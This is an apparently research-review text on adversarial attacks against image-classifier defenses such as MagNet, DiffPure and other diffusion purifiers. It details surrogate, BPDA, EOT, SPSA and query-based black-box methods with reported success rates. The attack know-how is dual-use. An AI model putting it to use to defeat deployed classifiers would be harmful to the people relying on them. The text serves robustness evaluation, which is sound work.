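Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, made that move within months. They trained 16 autoencoders for the defender and another 32 for the attacker, then looked for pictures that would get past all 32 at once. They also kept the detectors. Their attack minimizes

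‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

The first term keeps the alteration small. The second adds up the classifier's resistance over all the attacker's purifiers Rⱼ, where Z gives the classifier's scores before it converts them to probabilities and t is the wrong label that the attacker wants:

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

Each entry falls until label t leads by κ, which they set to 1, and then stops falling. The third term does the same for the detectors Dⱼ, each of which rejects an input when its score exceeds a threshold τⱼ:

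ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

The attack used stricter copies of the defender's detectors. The copies rejected 1% of ordinary pictures, while the defender's detectors rejected 0.1%. A picture that passes the stricter test has some margin for small differences between the copies and the real detectors. The attack then ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent and searched for suitable values of the weights c and d.

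On the first 1,000 test pictures of each dataset, with a wrong label chosen at random for each picture, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. It needed somewhat larger changes than an attack on the undefended classifier, with the average ℓ2 distance rising from 1.64 to 2.25 on the digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.45 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture changes each number by about 0.008, or 2/255. Carlini and Wagner hadn't tuned the number of copies, the margin or the thresholds, and they expected tuning to reduce the distances.

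This attacker succeeded in forcing a chosen label, which is harder than causing any error, as Meng's test required. The two tests also differed in other ways, including the number of copies, the value of κ and the loss term for the detectors, so the results don't show which difference mattered most.

Carlini and Wagner also leave open how much the attacker's data mattered. They don't say which pictures their 32 copies trained on. They probably used the standard training sets, in which case the attacker and defender shared all their data, but they report no comparison with copies trained on other pictures. They also don't say whether they trained the defender's 16 autoencoders with the term that pushes them apart. For the digits, they trained the networks with Meng's released code, and for CIFAR-10 they had to rebuild the defense and the classifier from the written description. The attack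 therefore beat a faithful reconstruction of MagNet rather than the original weights.

### Why trained weights make a poor key

The attacker only needs an autoencoder that behaves like the defender's, and two autoencoders can have quite different weights and still do almost the same thing to a picture. A cipher is different, because a nearly correct key gives the attacker nothing useful. If most of the weight settings that training produces behave alike, the enormous number of possible settings is a poor measure of how hard the attack is.

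A simplified calculation shows why attacking many copies works so much better than attacking one. Suppose the gradient through each trained copy has length 1 and consists of a part that all copies share and a private part that depends on the random start. Let s be the share of the squared length that belongs to the common part, and take the private parts to be at right angles to it and to one another. If the attacker follows the average gradient of m copies, the cosine between his direction and the gradient through the defender's unseen copy is

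cos θ = s / √( s + (1 − s)/m )

With one copy, the cosine is simply s. As m grows, the private parts cancel and the cosine approaches √s.

| Shared part s | 1 copy | 8 copies | 32 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

If only a twentieth of the squared gradient is common, 32 copies still make the attacker's direction more than three times as effective. These numbers are only an illustration, because real gradients change during the search and the parts they don't share won't be exactly unrelated. They are consistent with the results on MagNet, where images optimized against one autoencoder failed on the others, but images optimized against 32 worked on autoencoders the attacker had never seen.

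On this model, autoencoders can act as independent keys only if s is close to zero, which is hard to achieve. Every autoencoder feeds the same classifier, so their gradients already have a common part. They must also all reconstruct the same kind of image accurately. Training them on identical images probably increases s, but training them on similar images would still leave much of it. The term that makes the autoencoders differ should lower s. However, as Meng notes, a larger α makes them more diverse but also worse at reconstruction, and poor reconstructions reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

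Training more autoencoders by the same procedure doesn't help much either. It reduces the chance of a lucky guess, but this attacker averages over what the procedure tends to produce instead of guessing, and an extra autoencoder will usually be no harder to fool than the others. Random selection did force him to use a bit more distortion, but that is a much smaller benefit than a secret key gives a cipher.

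Meng also suggested mixing architectures and training settings, which varies the models more than random initialization does. This mix would make the attacker's copies less like the defender's, unless the attacker mixes designs too.

### An attack that needed no copy

The grey-box attack assumes that the attacker knows about MagNet and rebuilds it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* that an attacker might not need to do either. Their attacker had only the classifier and did not know about the defense.

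They used an attack called EAD, which adds a second measure of size to the ℓ2 attack:

minimize c · loss(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β‖x′ − x‖₁

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. After each step, EAD restores the original value of any pixel that has changed by no more than β and reduces every larger change by β. The final changes are concentrated on the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

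On handwritten digits, the plain ℓ2 attack got at most 10% of its pictures past MagNet, while EAD got up to 90.2% past it. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 52% and 79.8%. These are the highest rates over a range of confidence settings, and they occurred at settings of 15 or 20, well above the 0 used in the test of the eight autoencoders. Lu and colleagues explain the peak by saying that MagNet's purifier handles small alterations and its detectors catch large ones, but neither works well on medium-sized ones.

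They also tried stronger versions of the defense, some of which Meng had helped suggest. Adding two more detectors and increasing the filters in each layer from 3 to 256 cut EAD's best success rate on the digits to 66.3%. On CIFAR-10, the larger autoencoders improved the defense against the ℓ2 attack but raised EAD's best success rate to 93.7%.

The CIFAR-10 figures warrant some caution because Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and couldn't reproduce Meng's reported results. Their version already let through 52% of the ℓ2 attack's images, whereas the original stopped more than 80% at every confidence setting. The digit results are better evidence because the same MagNet worked well against one attack but failed against the other.

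The size of the alterations is less clear. For the most successful attack on the digits, the paper lists an average ℓ1 distance of 0.433 and an average ℓ2 distance of 2.803. These can't both be right, because the ℓ1 norm of any alteration is at least as large as its ℓ2 norm. If the ℓ2 figure is correct, EAD changed the pictures nearly twice as much as the ℓ2 attack, which averaged 1.477.

Still, this attacker used no training data for the autoencoders and no copy of them, and the defender's choice of key made no difference. MagNet had done well against defense-blind attackers partly because of which attacks were tried. When a defense-blind attack fails and a copy-based attack succeeds, a tester should therefore be slow to credit the whole difference to the copy, since a better attack on the bare classifier might have closed much of it.

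### One diffusion surrogate against eight purifiers

MagNet's autoencoders are tiny by current standards. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues ran a similar attack on much larger purifiers, including five based on diffusion models. The best known of these is DiffPure (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*), which adds noise and removes it much as Purify++ does. The other three purifiers were simple image operations with no training: a filter that averages neighboring pixels, a blur with added noise, and JPEG compression. Wang and colleagues also attacked the classifier without a purifier.

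The attacker's surrogate was a diffusion purifier that used a shortcut called DDIM to clean a picture in only three denoising steps, because differentiating through a long chain of steps takes too much memory. Because the purifier is random, the attacker averaged the loss over five runs at each of 40 PGD steps, which took about 2.3 minutes per picture. The attacker could not query the targets. The test used 500 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255, and an undefended ResNet-50 labelled the purified pictures in every system.

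The table compares a defense-blind PGD attack with attacks computed through two surrogates. It gives the share of images misclassified under each attack.

| Purifier under attack | Has trained weights | Defense-blind | Through the diffusion surrogate | Through the averaging filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0% | 87.6% | 51.4% |
| Averaging filter | No | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Noise and blur | No | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
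| JPEG compression | No | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | Yes | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| MimicDiffusion | Yes | 24.8% | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| ContrastDiff | Yes | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| DCDefense | Yes | 6.0% | 69.6% | 9.8% |
| SSNI | Yes | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

The diffusion surrogate raised the success rate against DiffPure from 6.0% to 63.6%. The success rate averaged 80.4% over all nine rows, 79.5% without the one row that has no purifier, and 72.6% over the five diffusion purifiers alone.

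Some of these successes may be mistakes the purifiers would make without an attack. Wang and colleagues say they kept only pictures that every system labelled correctly before the attack, yet they list clean accuracies from 87.0% to 97.8% for the eight purifiers. Randomness could explain this for a diffusion model, whose answer may change between runs, but not for the averaging filter, which always gives the same answer and has a clean accuracy of 87.0%. DiffPure's clean accuracy was 95.2%, so the defense-blind attack's success rate of 6.0% was only slightly above the purifier's ordinary error rate of 4.8%. The surrogate attack's success rate is so far above 4.8% that these errors hardly affect the result.

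The attack could also have been stronger. With ten runs per step instead of five, success on DiffPure rose to 67.4%, at about nine times the compute. At a budget of 8/255, success reached 97.8%. When the attacker had to produce a chosen wrong label at 16/255, the surrogate attack succeeded on DiffPure 66.0% of the time and the defense-blind attack never did, which general damage to the picture can't easily explain.

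A rough copy of the purifier worked nearly as well as a closer one. Cutting the surrogate from three denoising steps to one lowered the attack's success rate on DiffPure only from 63.6% to 57.6%, and using five steps raised it to 64.0%. The attack method mattered more. With the same surrogate, an attack that computes gradients as if the purifier left its input unchanged fooled DiffPure only 15.8% of the time.

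### Where the transfer came from

Wang and colleagues conclude that breaching one purifier can expose a whole family of them. The table supports this well for an attacker who has the classifier, but it gives much less evidence about how far shared training data was responsible.

All the systems used the same ResNet-50, whose weights the attacker knew. Wang and colleagues kept it fixed so that only the purifier would vary, and they argue that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable. The last column of the table supports this. Attacks computed through the averaging filter, which used the same classifier, fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

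An attacker may still need the same classifier as the defender, even if that isn't enough. In the budget check that Wang and colleagues ran on undefended classifiers, plain PGD on the ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled the other three only 2.8% of the time on average. For an attacker who had to guess both the classifier and the purifier, 63.6% is probably far too high an estimate of success. The result applies most directly to a builder who puts a private purifier in front of a classifier that anyone can download.

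Shared training data can't explain why the attack succeeded 94.2% of the time on an averaging filter and 82.2% of the time on JPEG compression, because neither is trained. The more likely reason is that they are weaker purifiers. An alteration that survives a diffusion model will often survive a blur, but the attacks computed through the averaging filter show that the reverse is rarely true.

Wang and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture each purifier is sensitive to by adding random patterns to the input, running the purifier repeatedly, and marking where the output changed. The similarity between maps was positive for every pair of purifiers, including pairs of a trained and an untrained one. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the picture itself or from the general task of smoothing away small changes. The maps show where a purifier is sensitive but not in which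 direction an attacker should change the input, so they are weaker evidence about transfer than the attacks themselves.

The choice of surrogate made a great difference for the remaining five purifiers, which all use diffusion. The surrogate could have resembled them because it had similar training data, because they all add noise and remove it, or because it contained the same network. Few people train a diffusion model on ImageNet from scratch when they can download one. The public code for DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, has users download a pretrained ImageNet model called Guided Diffusion. The code for tmlr-group's *SSNI* builds on DiffPure's, so it may well load the same model. Wang and colleagues list each purifier's number of steps and amount of noise but don't identify its pretrained network, so shared weights are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

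If the surrogate and DiffPure ran the same network, the attacker had the defender's trained weights and lacked only the sampling settings. That would be close to a white-box attack, and a builder who trained a new diffusion model on private pictures might be safer than the 63.6% suggests. The attack on MagNet is a reason not to count on this, because it succeeded almost every time even though the attacker's copies had their own weights. But those copies were tiny autoencoders, probably trained on the defender's own data. A direct test would be to train two diffusion purifiers from scratch, on the same pictures in one run and on separate pictures in another, and use one as the surrogate to attack the other while keeping the classifier fixed.

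## Attacking through a component whose weights are known

An attacker who has the purifier's actual weights doesn't need to train a copy. He can search for an alteration d against the real system. If w_f and w_g are the trained weights of the classifier and the purifier, his problem for a picture x with true label y is

maximize L( f( g(x + d; w_g); w_f ), y ) over d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The training sets D_f and D_g don't appear in it. They shaped the weights, but after training the system's answer to a picture depends only on the weights and any noise the purifier adds. If two purifiers trained on different pictures ended up with identical weights, any alteration that beat one would work just as well on the other. Knowing the training pictures, or that the sets overlap, therefore can't raise the maximum for an attacker who already has both sets of weights. The pictures might help him search faster,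 perhaps by suggesting good starting points.

Overlap may still make a system more or less robust, because different training data lead to different weights. A white-box test includes that effect without requiring the tester to guess what data an attacker would hold, which is convenient whether or not white-box results should be the main standard. The hard part is finding the maximum of the attack's objective.

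### The gradient through a purifier

The chain rule splits the gradient that PGD follows into two factors:

∇ₓL = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), where z = g(x)

The second factor is the classifier's gradient at the purified picture z. J_g is the purifier's Jacobian, a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes.

A toy purifier with two pixels shows why the Jacobian matters. It keeps the first pixel and replaces the second with a copy of the first. Suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified picture is (1, −3). An attacker who ignores the purifier raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε. Both purified pixels then rise by ε, and the loss falls by 2ε, since ε − 3ε = −2ε. Applying the chain rule through the purifier gives (−2, 0) as the gradient with respect to the original picture, so lowering the first pixel by ε raises the loss by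 2ε.

A diffusion purifier runs its network many times in a row, so the attacker has to multiply the Jacobians of all the steps. DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps in the CIFAR-10 settings used in *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024). Standard software runs out of memory because it keeps the intermediate values from every step to work backwards. Checkpointing avoids this by storing only the image after each step. The attacker then works back one step at a time, rerunning the network to recover the intermediate values. This takes about one extra pass through the purifier.

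### Replacing a gradient and averaging over noise

Some purifiers have no useful Jacobian. JPEG compression rounds numbers, for instance, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The usual repair is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards but substitutes an easier function on the way back, typically one that leaves its input unchanged:

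∇ₓL ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), where z = g(x)

This works if the purifier changes pictures only slightly. In the two-pixel example, it gives exactly the direction that helped the classifier. Wang and colleagues attacked eight purifiers through one diffusion surrogate. They found that averaging filters, blurs and JPEG largely preserve a clean picture, while diffusion purifiers change its structure more. They say this is why BPDA does so much worse against diffusion purifiers.

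The other common repair deals with randomness. A diffusion purifier adds fresh noise each time, so the gradient from a single run may say little about the next one. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over N runs, where gᵢ is the purifier with its i-th draw of noise:

∇ₓL ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓL( f(gᵢ(x)), y )

The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so going from 10 runs to 64 cuts it by a factor of about 2.5. Earlier tests of diffusion purifiers typically used 10 to 20 runs. Kassis and colleagues measured the spread on one CIFAR-10 image and found that it kept falling until about 64 runs.

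Averaging can also fail when the runs are vulnerable to opposite changes in the input, and more runs won't fix this. Suppose raising a certain pixel's value makes half of the runs give a wrong label, and lowering it makes the other half do so. The average gradient for that pixel is close to zero, although the attacker could fool half of the runs by changing it in either direction. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), call this a gradient dilemma. Their attack estimates which runs share a weakness and gives those runs more weight in the average.

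### Gradient masking and failed attacks

A model masks its gradients when it still has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. Masking is easy to introduce, even by accident. For example, a builder could replace the classifier's scores with a 1 for the top label and a 0 for every other label. The labels wouldn't change, so every adversarial example would still work, but the gradient would be zero almost everywhere and PGD would fail to find them.

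Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a quantity for this problem, which they call obscurity:

obscurity = average loss under the worst alterations − average loss under the alterations the attack found

Nobody can normally compute the first term, so even an attacker with all the weights can't tell from a failed attack whether the system is robust. But anyone can verify a successful attack by running the altered picture through the system.

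One way to check for masking is to attack without gradients. Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA, which draws a random vector v with an entry of +1 or −1 for each pixel value, runs the system on x + δv and x − δv, and uses the difference in loss to estimate the gradient:

[ L(x + δv) − L(x − δv) ] / (2δ) · v

The attacker averages this gradient estimate over many random vectors and takes a step. On ImageNet at 2/255, SPSA cut the accuracy of a classifier behind JPEG compression from 15% to 0%. PixelDefend is a purifier that slightly changes each picture to make it more likely under a generative model. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75% under the strongest attack in its original evaluation and 10% under SPSA.

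SPSA was weaker than PGD against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of pictures. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the network's gradients were not masked.

### The denoiser that fell to 0%

The most striking result in Uesato and colleagues did not require repairing the gradient. It concerned a denoiser that Liao and colleagues had trained on adversarial pictures, so that the classifier's scores on a purified picture would match its scores on the clean original. The denoiser won a 2017 competition in which defenses faced more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of them. Even in Liao and colleagues' "white-box" test, the attacker was defense-blind, because the attack was transferred from the undefended classifier.

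Uesato and colleagues repeated that test on ImageNet at 2/255, and the defended system kept 75% accuracy. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%. The earlier score was high because the first attack left out the denoiser. Masking can't explain it, since the denoiser was differentiable from end to end. The second attack didn't use any of the denoiser's training images.

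Detectors can fail in the same way. One detector rejected images to which a generative model assigned a low likelihood. It caught 99.7% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images made with PGD, while rejecting 1% of clean images. When the attacker added the likelihood to the attack's objective, the detector caught none at the same threshold.

### Diffusion purification under attack

Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack than that denoiser because they run many steps, use randomness and need a lot of compute. Researchers have been correcting one another's white-box tests of them since 2022.

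Nie and colleagues attacked their own DiffPure with the adjoint method, which saves memory but approximates the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, proposed computing the gradient through a shorter chain of denoising steps, perhaps 10 instead of 100, and testing the resulting images on the full purifier. They call this a surrogate process, but it uses the purifier's own weights. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a separate loss at every denoising step.

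Kassis and colleagues then wrote code to compute exact gradients and found mistakes in earlier versions. One was a rounding difference that made the backward pass run the network at slightly different times from the forward pass. With DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 settings, the resulting error was as large as the gradient, though they measured this on a single image.

The table covers DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 in every row but the last. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks. Because DiffPure is randomized, the results also depend on the rule for counting an answer as correct.

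| Test | Attack | Counts as correct if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | One purification is right | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened chain | One purification is right | 48.28% |
| *DiffAttack* | AutoAttack with per-step losses | One purification is right | 46.88% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradient | One purification is right | 48.05% |
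| *DiffHammer* | Weighted average of runs | Average over ten purifications | 42.54% |
| *DiffHammer* | Weighted average of runs | All ten are right | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradient | All ten are right | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradient | The majority of ten is right | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency attack, no ε | The majority of 128 is right | 3.13% |

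The first four rows use one classifier, and the other five use a larger one of the same design. The test sets were small, with 256 images for Kassis and colleagues and 512 for DiffHammer. With 256 images, a score near 48% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the second, third and fourth rows are effectively tied.

### Better gradients

Comparing the first row with the fourth gives the cleanest measure of the effect of gradient quality. Both tests used AutoAttack on the same purifier and classifier, with the same budget and rule. The better gradient, which also averaged over 128 runs per step, lowered robust accuracy by 22.6 points. DiffPure itself hadn't changed, so the first figure overstated its robustness.

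The correction was larger for GDMP, a diffusion purifier that guides its output to stay close to the input image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy was 90.06% against an attacker unaware of the defense, 75.59% under BPDA, 24.53% with the shortened chain and 19.53% with the exact gradient. The first drop comes from the attacker knowing about the purifier, and the remaining 56 points come mostly from computing the gradient accurately.

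MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input image only for guidance. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues say the original attack missed the gradient through the guidance, which is the only path from the image to the loss in this design. With that gradient included, a majority vote over 128 purifications classified only 25.78% of images correctly under perturbations of up to 8/255.

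*DiffAttack* found that a moderate amount of noising gave the best robust accuracy, partly because gradients are easier to compute through a short process. This is another hint of masking, since it suggests that some of the benefit of a longer process came from making gradients harder for the attacker to compute.

The dispute over averaging is less settled. Kassis and colleagues found that DiffHammer's code used different steps forwards and backwards. Correcting this lowered DiffPure's all-ten score under DiffHammer's attack from 22.66% to 10.16%, against 17.19% for plain averaging. They put such differences down to chance, but the gap between the two attacks is 18 pictures out of 256, which is rather a lot. Under a majority vote, the two attacks were within three pictures of each other on DiffPure, and plain averaging was clearly the better attack on GDMP. Selective weighting may help on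 some purifiers, but these tests don't show that it helps in general.

### Different rules and different budgets

*DiffHammer* reports that DiffPure's accuracy under attack is 42.54% when averaged over ten purifications. Under the same attack, it falls to 22.66% if a picture counts as correct only when all ten runs are right. Part of this drop isn't due to the attack, since the stricter rule also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, from 90.98% to 76.56%.

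If each purification of a picture fails independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one failure in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Kassis and colleagues checked ten purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first failure, so a picture could be purified up to 1,000 times. The resulting 17.19% is relevant if a real attacker can resubmit pictures, but it is too pessimistic if the attacker gets only one try, because a white-box attacker knows the purifier's weights but not the noise it will draw next.

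The low-frequency attack changes groups of neighboring pixels together, which makes the alteration harder for the purifier's noise to drown out. Instead of ε, it limits a learned measure of how different two pictures look to a person. Accuracy fell from 39.45% to 3.13%, even though the defense now voted over 128 purifications, which should have raised accuracy. These alterations may lie well outside the 8/255 limit, so the result doesn't establish DiffPure's accuracy at that limit. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help either, and accuracy was 0.78%.

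*TARO* (May 2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, averaging 20 runs per step. A version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both scored 0.0%. *TARO* also proposes a new purifier and reports that it held up substantially better, including against images made to fool the DiffPure version. The purifier's designers ran those tests themselves, and the series of results since 2022 is a good reason to wait for an independent attack.

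### How much of the protection is noise

*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested two purifiers, one deterministic and one random. Both learn a continuous path from one kind of picture to another. The deterministic version trained on pairs of clean pictures and PGD pictures made against the classifier, so it shares data with its target about as closely as a defense can. The random version trained on clean pictures and Gaussian noise, and it adds new noise as it purifies.

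On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the deterministic version scored 92.23% against defense-blind PGD and 1.17% against DiffHammer's white-box attack. The random version scored 88.81% and 43.12% against the same attacks, averaged over ten purifications. On CIFAR-100, the white-box scores were 0.38% for the deterministic version and 16.06% for the random one. Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of the purifiers they tested is practical against an attacker with full gradient access. They used DiffHammer's released code for the attack, so if Kassis and colleagues are right about the mismatch, even these white-box scores may be too high.

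The two versions also differ in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tries to isolate it with a deterministic white-box setting, which removes the protection that randomness provides. It concludes that diffusion purifiers mostly rely on randomness to evade the attacker's chosen direction and do little to remove the alteration. Wang and colleagues' maps of purifier sensitivity partly agree with this conclusion. In most places, the purifiers suppressed or redirected small changes, and they rarely restored the original response.

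*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this randomness has raised concerns about gradient masking. Noise in the attacker's gradient estimate is a form of masking, which he can reduce by averaging more runs. But if the defender draws new noise after the attacker has submitted his picture, that does protect the classifier, at least for one attempt. The 39.45% under a majority vote suggests that some robustness at 8/255 survives exact gradients, since the undefended classifier in FlowPure's tests scored 0.04% under PGD at the same budget.

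Adding a purifier can also make a robust classifier less robust. In *DiffHammer*, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier alone had 60.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. With DiffPure in front, it averaged 51.75% under the most effective attack.

### Certified smoothing

All of these scores depend on which attacks people have tried. Certified defenses instead come with a mathematical guarantee, and randomized smoothing is the kind that fits most naturally with a purifier. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a picture, classifies the result, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and answers with the most common label. Ordinary classifiers handle noisy pictures badly, so denoised smoothing puts a trained denoiser, which can be a diffusion model, in front of the classifier. Each vote is then f(g(x + noise)).

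Let p be the probability that a vote goes to the winning label. An attacker who alters the picture by an ℓ2 distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy pictures by r. In the worst case, the noisy pictures that get the winning label all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and he pushes the cloud straight across it. Even then, the winning label keeps a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The label can't change while this stays above one half, which it does for every alteration with

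r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, the certified radius is about 0.58. The guarantee holds whatever function f(g(·)) is, so it holds against an attacker who has every weight and every training image, and against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee covers only the vote, so a system that purifies once and answers doesn't have it. The noise has to be Gaussian and unpredictable to the attacker. The defender can only estimate p from a finite number of votes, which leaves a small chance of error that the defender chooses in advance. The certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, so the label may still be wrong.

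The guarantee also covers only small ℓ2 changes. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, three times the example's radius of 0.58. That radius guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.7/255. Kassis and colleagues object that alterations can exceed the certified radius and still be imperceptible. They also consider certification computationally prohibitive, since it takes thousands of runs per picture.

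The certified radius grows slowly with the number of votes. With σ at 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 0.38, 1,000 votes give 0.62 and 10,000 give 0.80. Collaert and colleagues needed 1.33 seconds to run DiffPure and the classifier on 64 pictures. At that speed, 1,000 votes on one picture would take about 21 seconds. A single-step denoiser would be much faster.

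The other way to increase the radius is to add more noise, which lowers accuracy. FlowPure's random version gives a rough idea of how much. At its highest noise setting, it mixes 80% picture with 20% noise, equivalent to a σ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 85.20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.81% for the classifier alone, and 53.45% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.73%. These figures are for single runs of a purifier that also adds noise along the way, and a vote would probably recover some of the lost accuracy. Certified accuracy at any given radius is lower than the vote's clean accuracy, because a picture counts only if its label is right and its certified radius is at least that large.

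## What a defense reveals when it can be queried

Even if a defense's builder keeps every weight secret, an attacker can pose as a user, send it images and read the labels it returns. With enough labels, the attacker can train a surrogate model and attack that, or use the labels directly to guide the search for an altered image that fools the defense. Some components also leak details of how they work or of their training data.

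### Training a surrogate on the system's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that automatically trained models on uploaded data. They had uploaded the training pictures themselves, but they didn't use those pictures or the model's weights or probabilities in the attack. They saw only the label the classifier returned for each picture they submitted.

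The attack starts from a small seed set S₀. The attacker has the system label it and trains a surrogate F on the answers. He then needs more pictures that are worth asking about. Random noise didn't work, so Papernot and colleagues made new pictures out of the old ones:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ { x + λ · sign( ∇ₓ F(x)[O(x)] ) : x in Sₖ }

O(x) is the label the system returned, F(x)[O(x)] is the surrogate's score for that label, and λ is the step size, 0.1. Each new picture lies in the direction that changes the surrogate's score fastest, where another label from the real system should help most. The attacker has the system label the new pictures, retrains the surrogate and repeats.

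In one run, the seeds were 100 digits that the researchers drew with a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the set had grown to 6,400 pictures. The surrogate trained on them recognized only 67.00% of ordinary test digits, but MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 78.72% of the pictures altered to fool the surrogate. With 150 seeds from the public test set, the surrogate's accuracy was 81.20%, and this transfer rate was 84.24%. The transfer rate was therefore only about 5.5 points lower for an attacker who had none of the builder's pictures and none from the same source. Both transfer rates are for a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very large by the standards of color photographs.

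If the set doubles every round, the queries soon become expensive or easy to notice. Papernot and colleagues therefore let it double for σ rounds and then add only κ new pictures per round, which takes n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries for n seeds and ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

### Why the labels depend on the component

When a purifier g processes inputs before the classifier f, querying the defense with x returns the label from f(g(x)). The original training labels only record what each image shows, so they contain no information about g.

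The two-pixel purifier from the white-box calculation overwrites the second pixel, so changing that pixel never changes the system's label. A surrogate trained on enough of the system's labels will learn to ignore that pixel, and an attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient will change only the first one, even if he doesn't know there is a purifier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that only the surrogate has to be differentiable, so the attack gets around gradient masking in the real system.

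Most labels will contain very little of this information, though. A good purifier doesn't change the labels of ordinary pictures, so the defended and undefended systems mostly agree on them. The informative pictures are those near a boundary between labels, where purification can change the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether a surrogate learns enough from these pictures to matter.

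### Nine defenses and five shares of the data

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) ran this attack on nine defenses using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and varied how much of the training set the attacker held.

Three of the defenses transform the input. ComDefend is a purifier that compresses and rebuilds each picture with autoencoders. For CIFAR-10, these autoencoders were trained on the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier. Feature Distillation is a modified form of JPEG compression. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random sequence of image operations, and the number in its name gives the length of the sequence, so BaRT-4 applies four.

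Two other defenses can reject an input. The Odds are Odd (Odds) adds noise to an image many times and tests how the classifier's scores change, using thresholds based on adversarial images made with PGD against that classifier. Buffer Zones (BUZz) runs several classifiers (eight in BUZz-8), each behind its own secret transformation, and rejects an image unless they all agree.

The Distribution Classifier resizes and pads the image at random, then passes the distribution of the classifier's outputs to a second trained model. The remaining defenses change the classifier itself by training an ensemble to disagree on wrong labels (ADP), encoding labels as error-correcting codes (ECOC), or using a discontinuous activation function (k-WTA).

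The attacker held 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 1% of the training pictures, had the defended system relabel them, and ran four rounds of Papernot and colleagues' procedure. For comparison, another attacker had the whole training set with its original labels but made no queries. Mahmood and colleagues report each defense's accuracy minus that of an undefended network. The tables add the undefended figure back to give the share of altered pictures that failed to fool the system. The pictures were altered with an untargeted attack with momentum, the most effective attack on the undefended network. A rejected picture counts as a success for the defense.

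On CIFAR-10:

| Defense | No queries, all data | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 79.3% | 59.7% | 42.6% | 39.2% | 25.9% |
| ComDefend | 36.4% | 90.2% | 67.5% | 35.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
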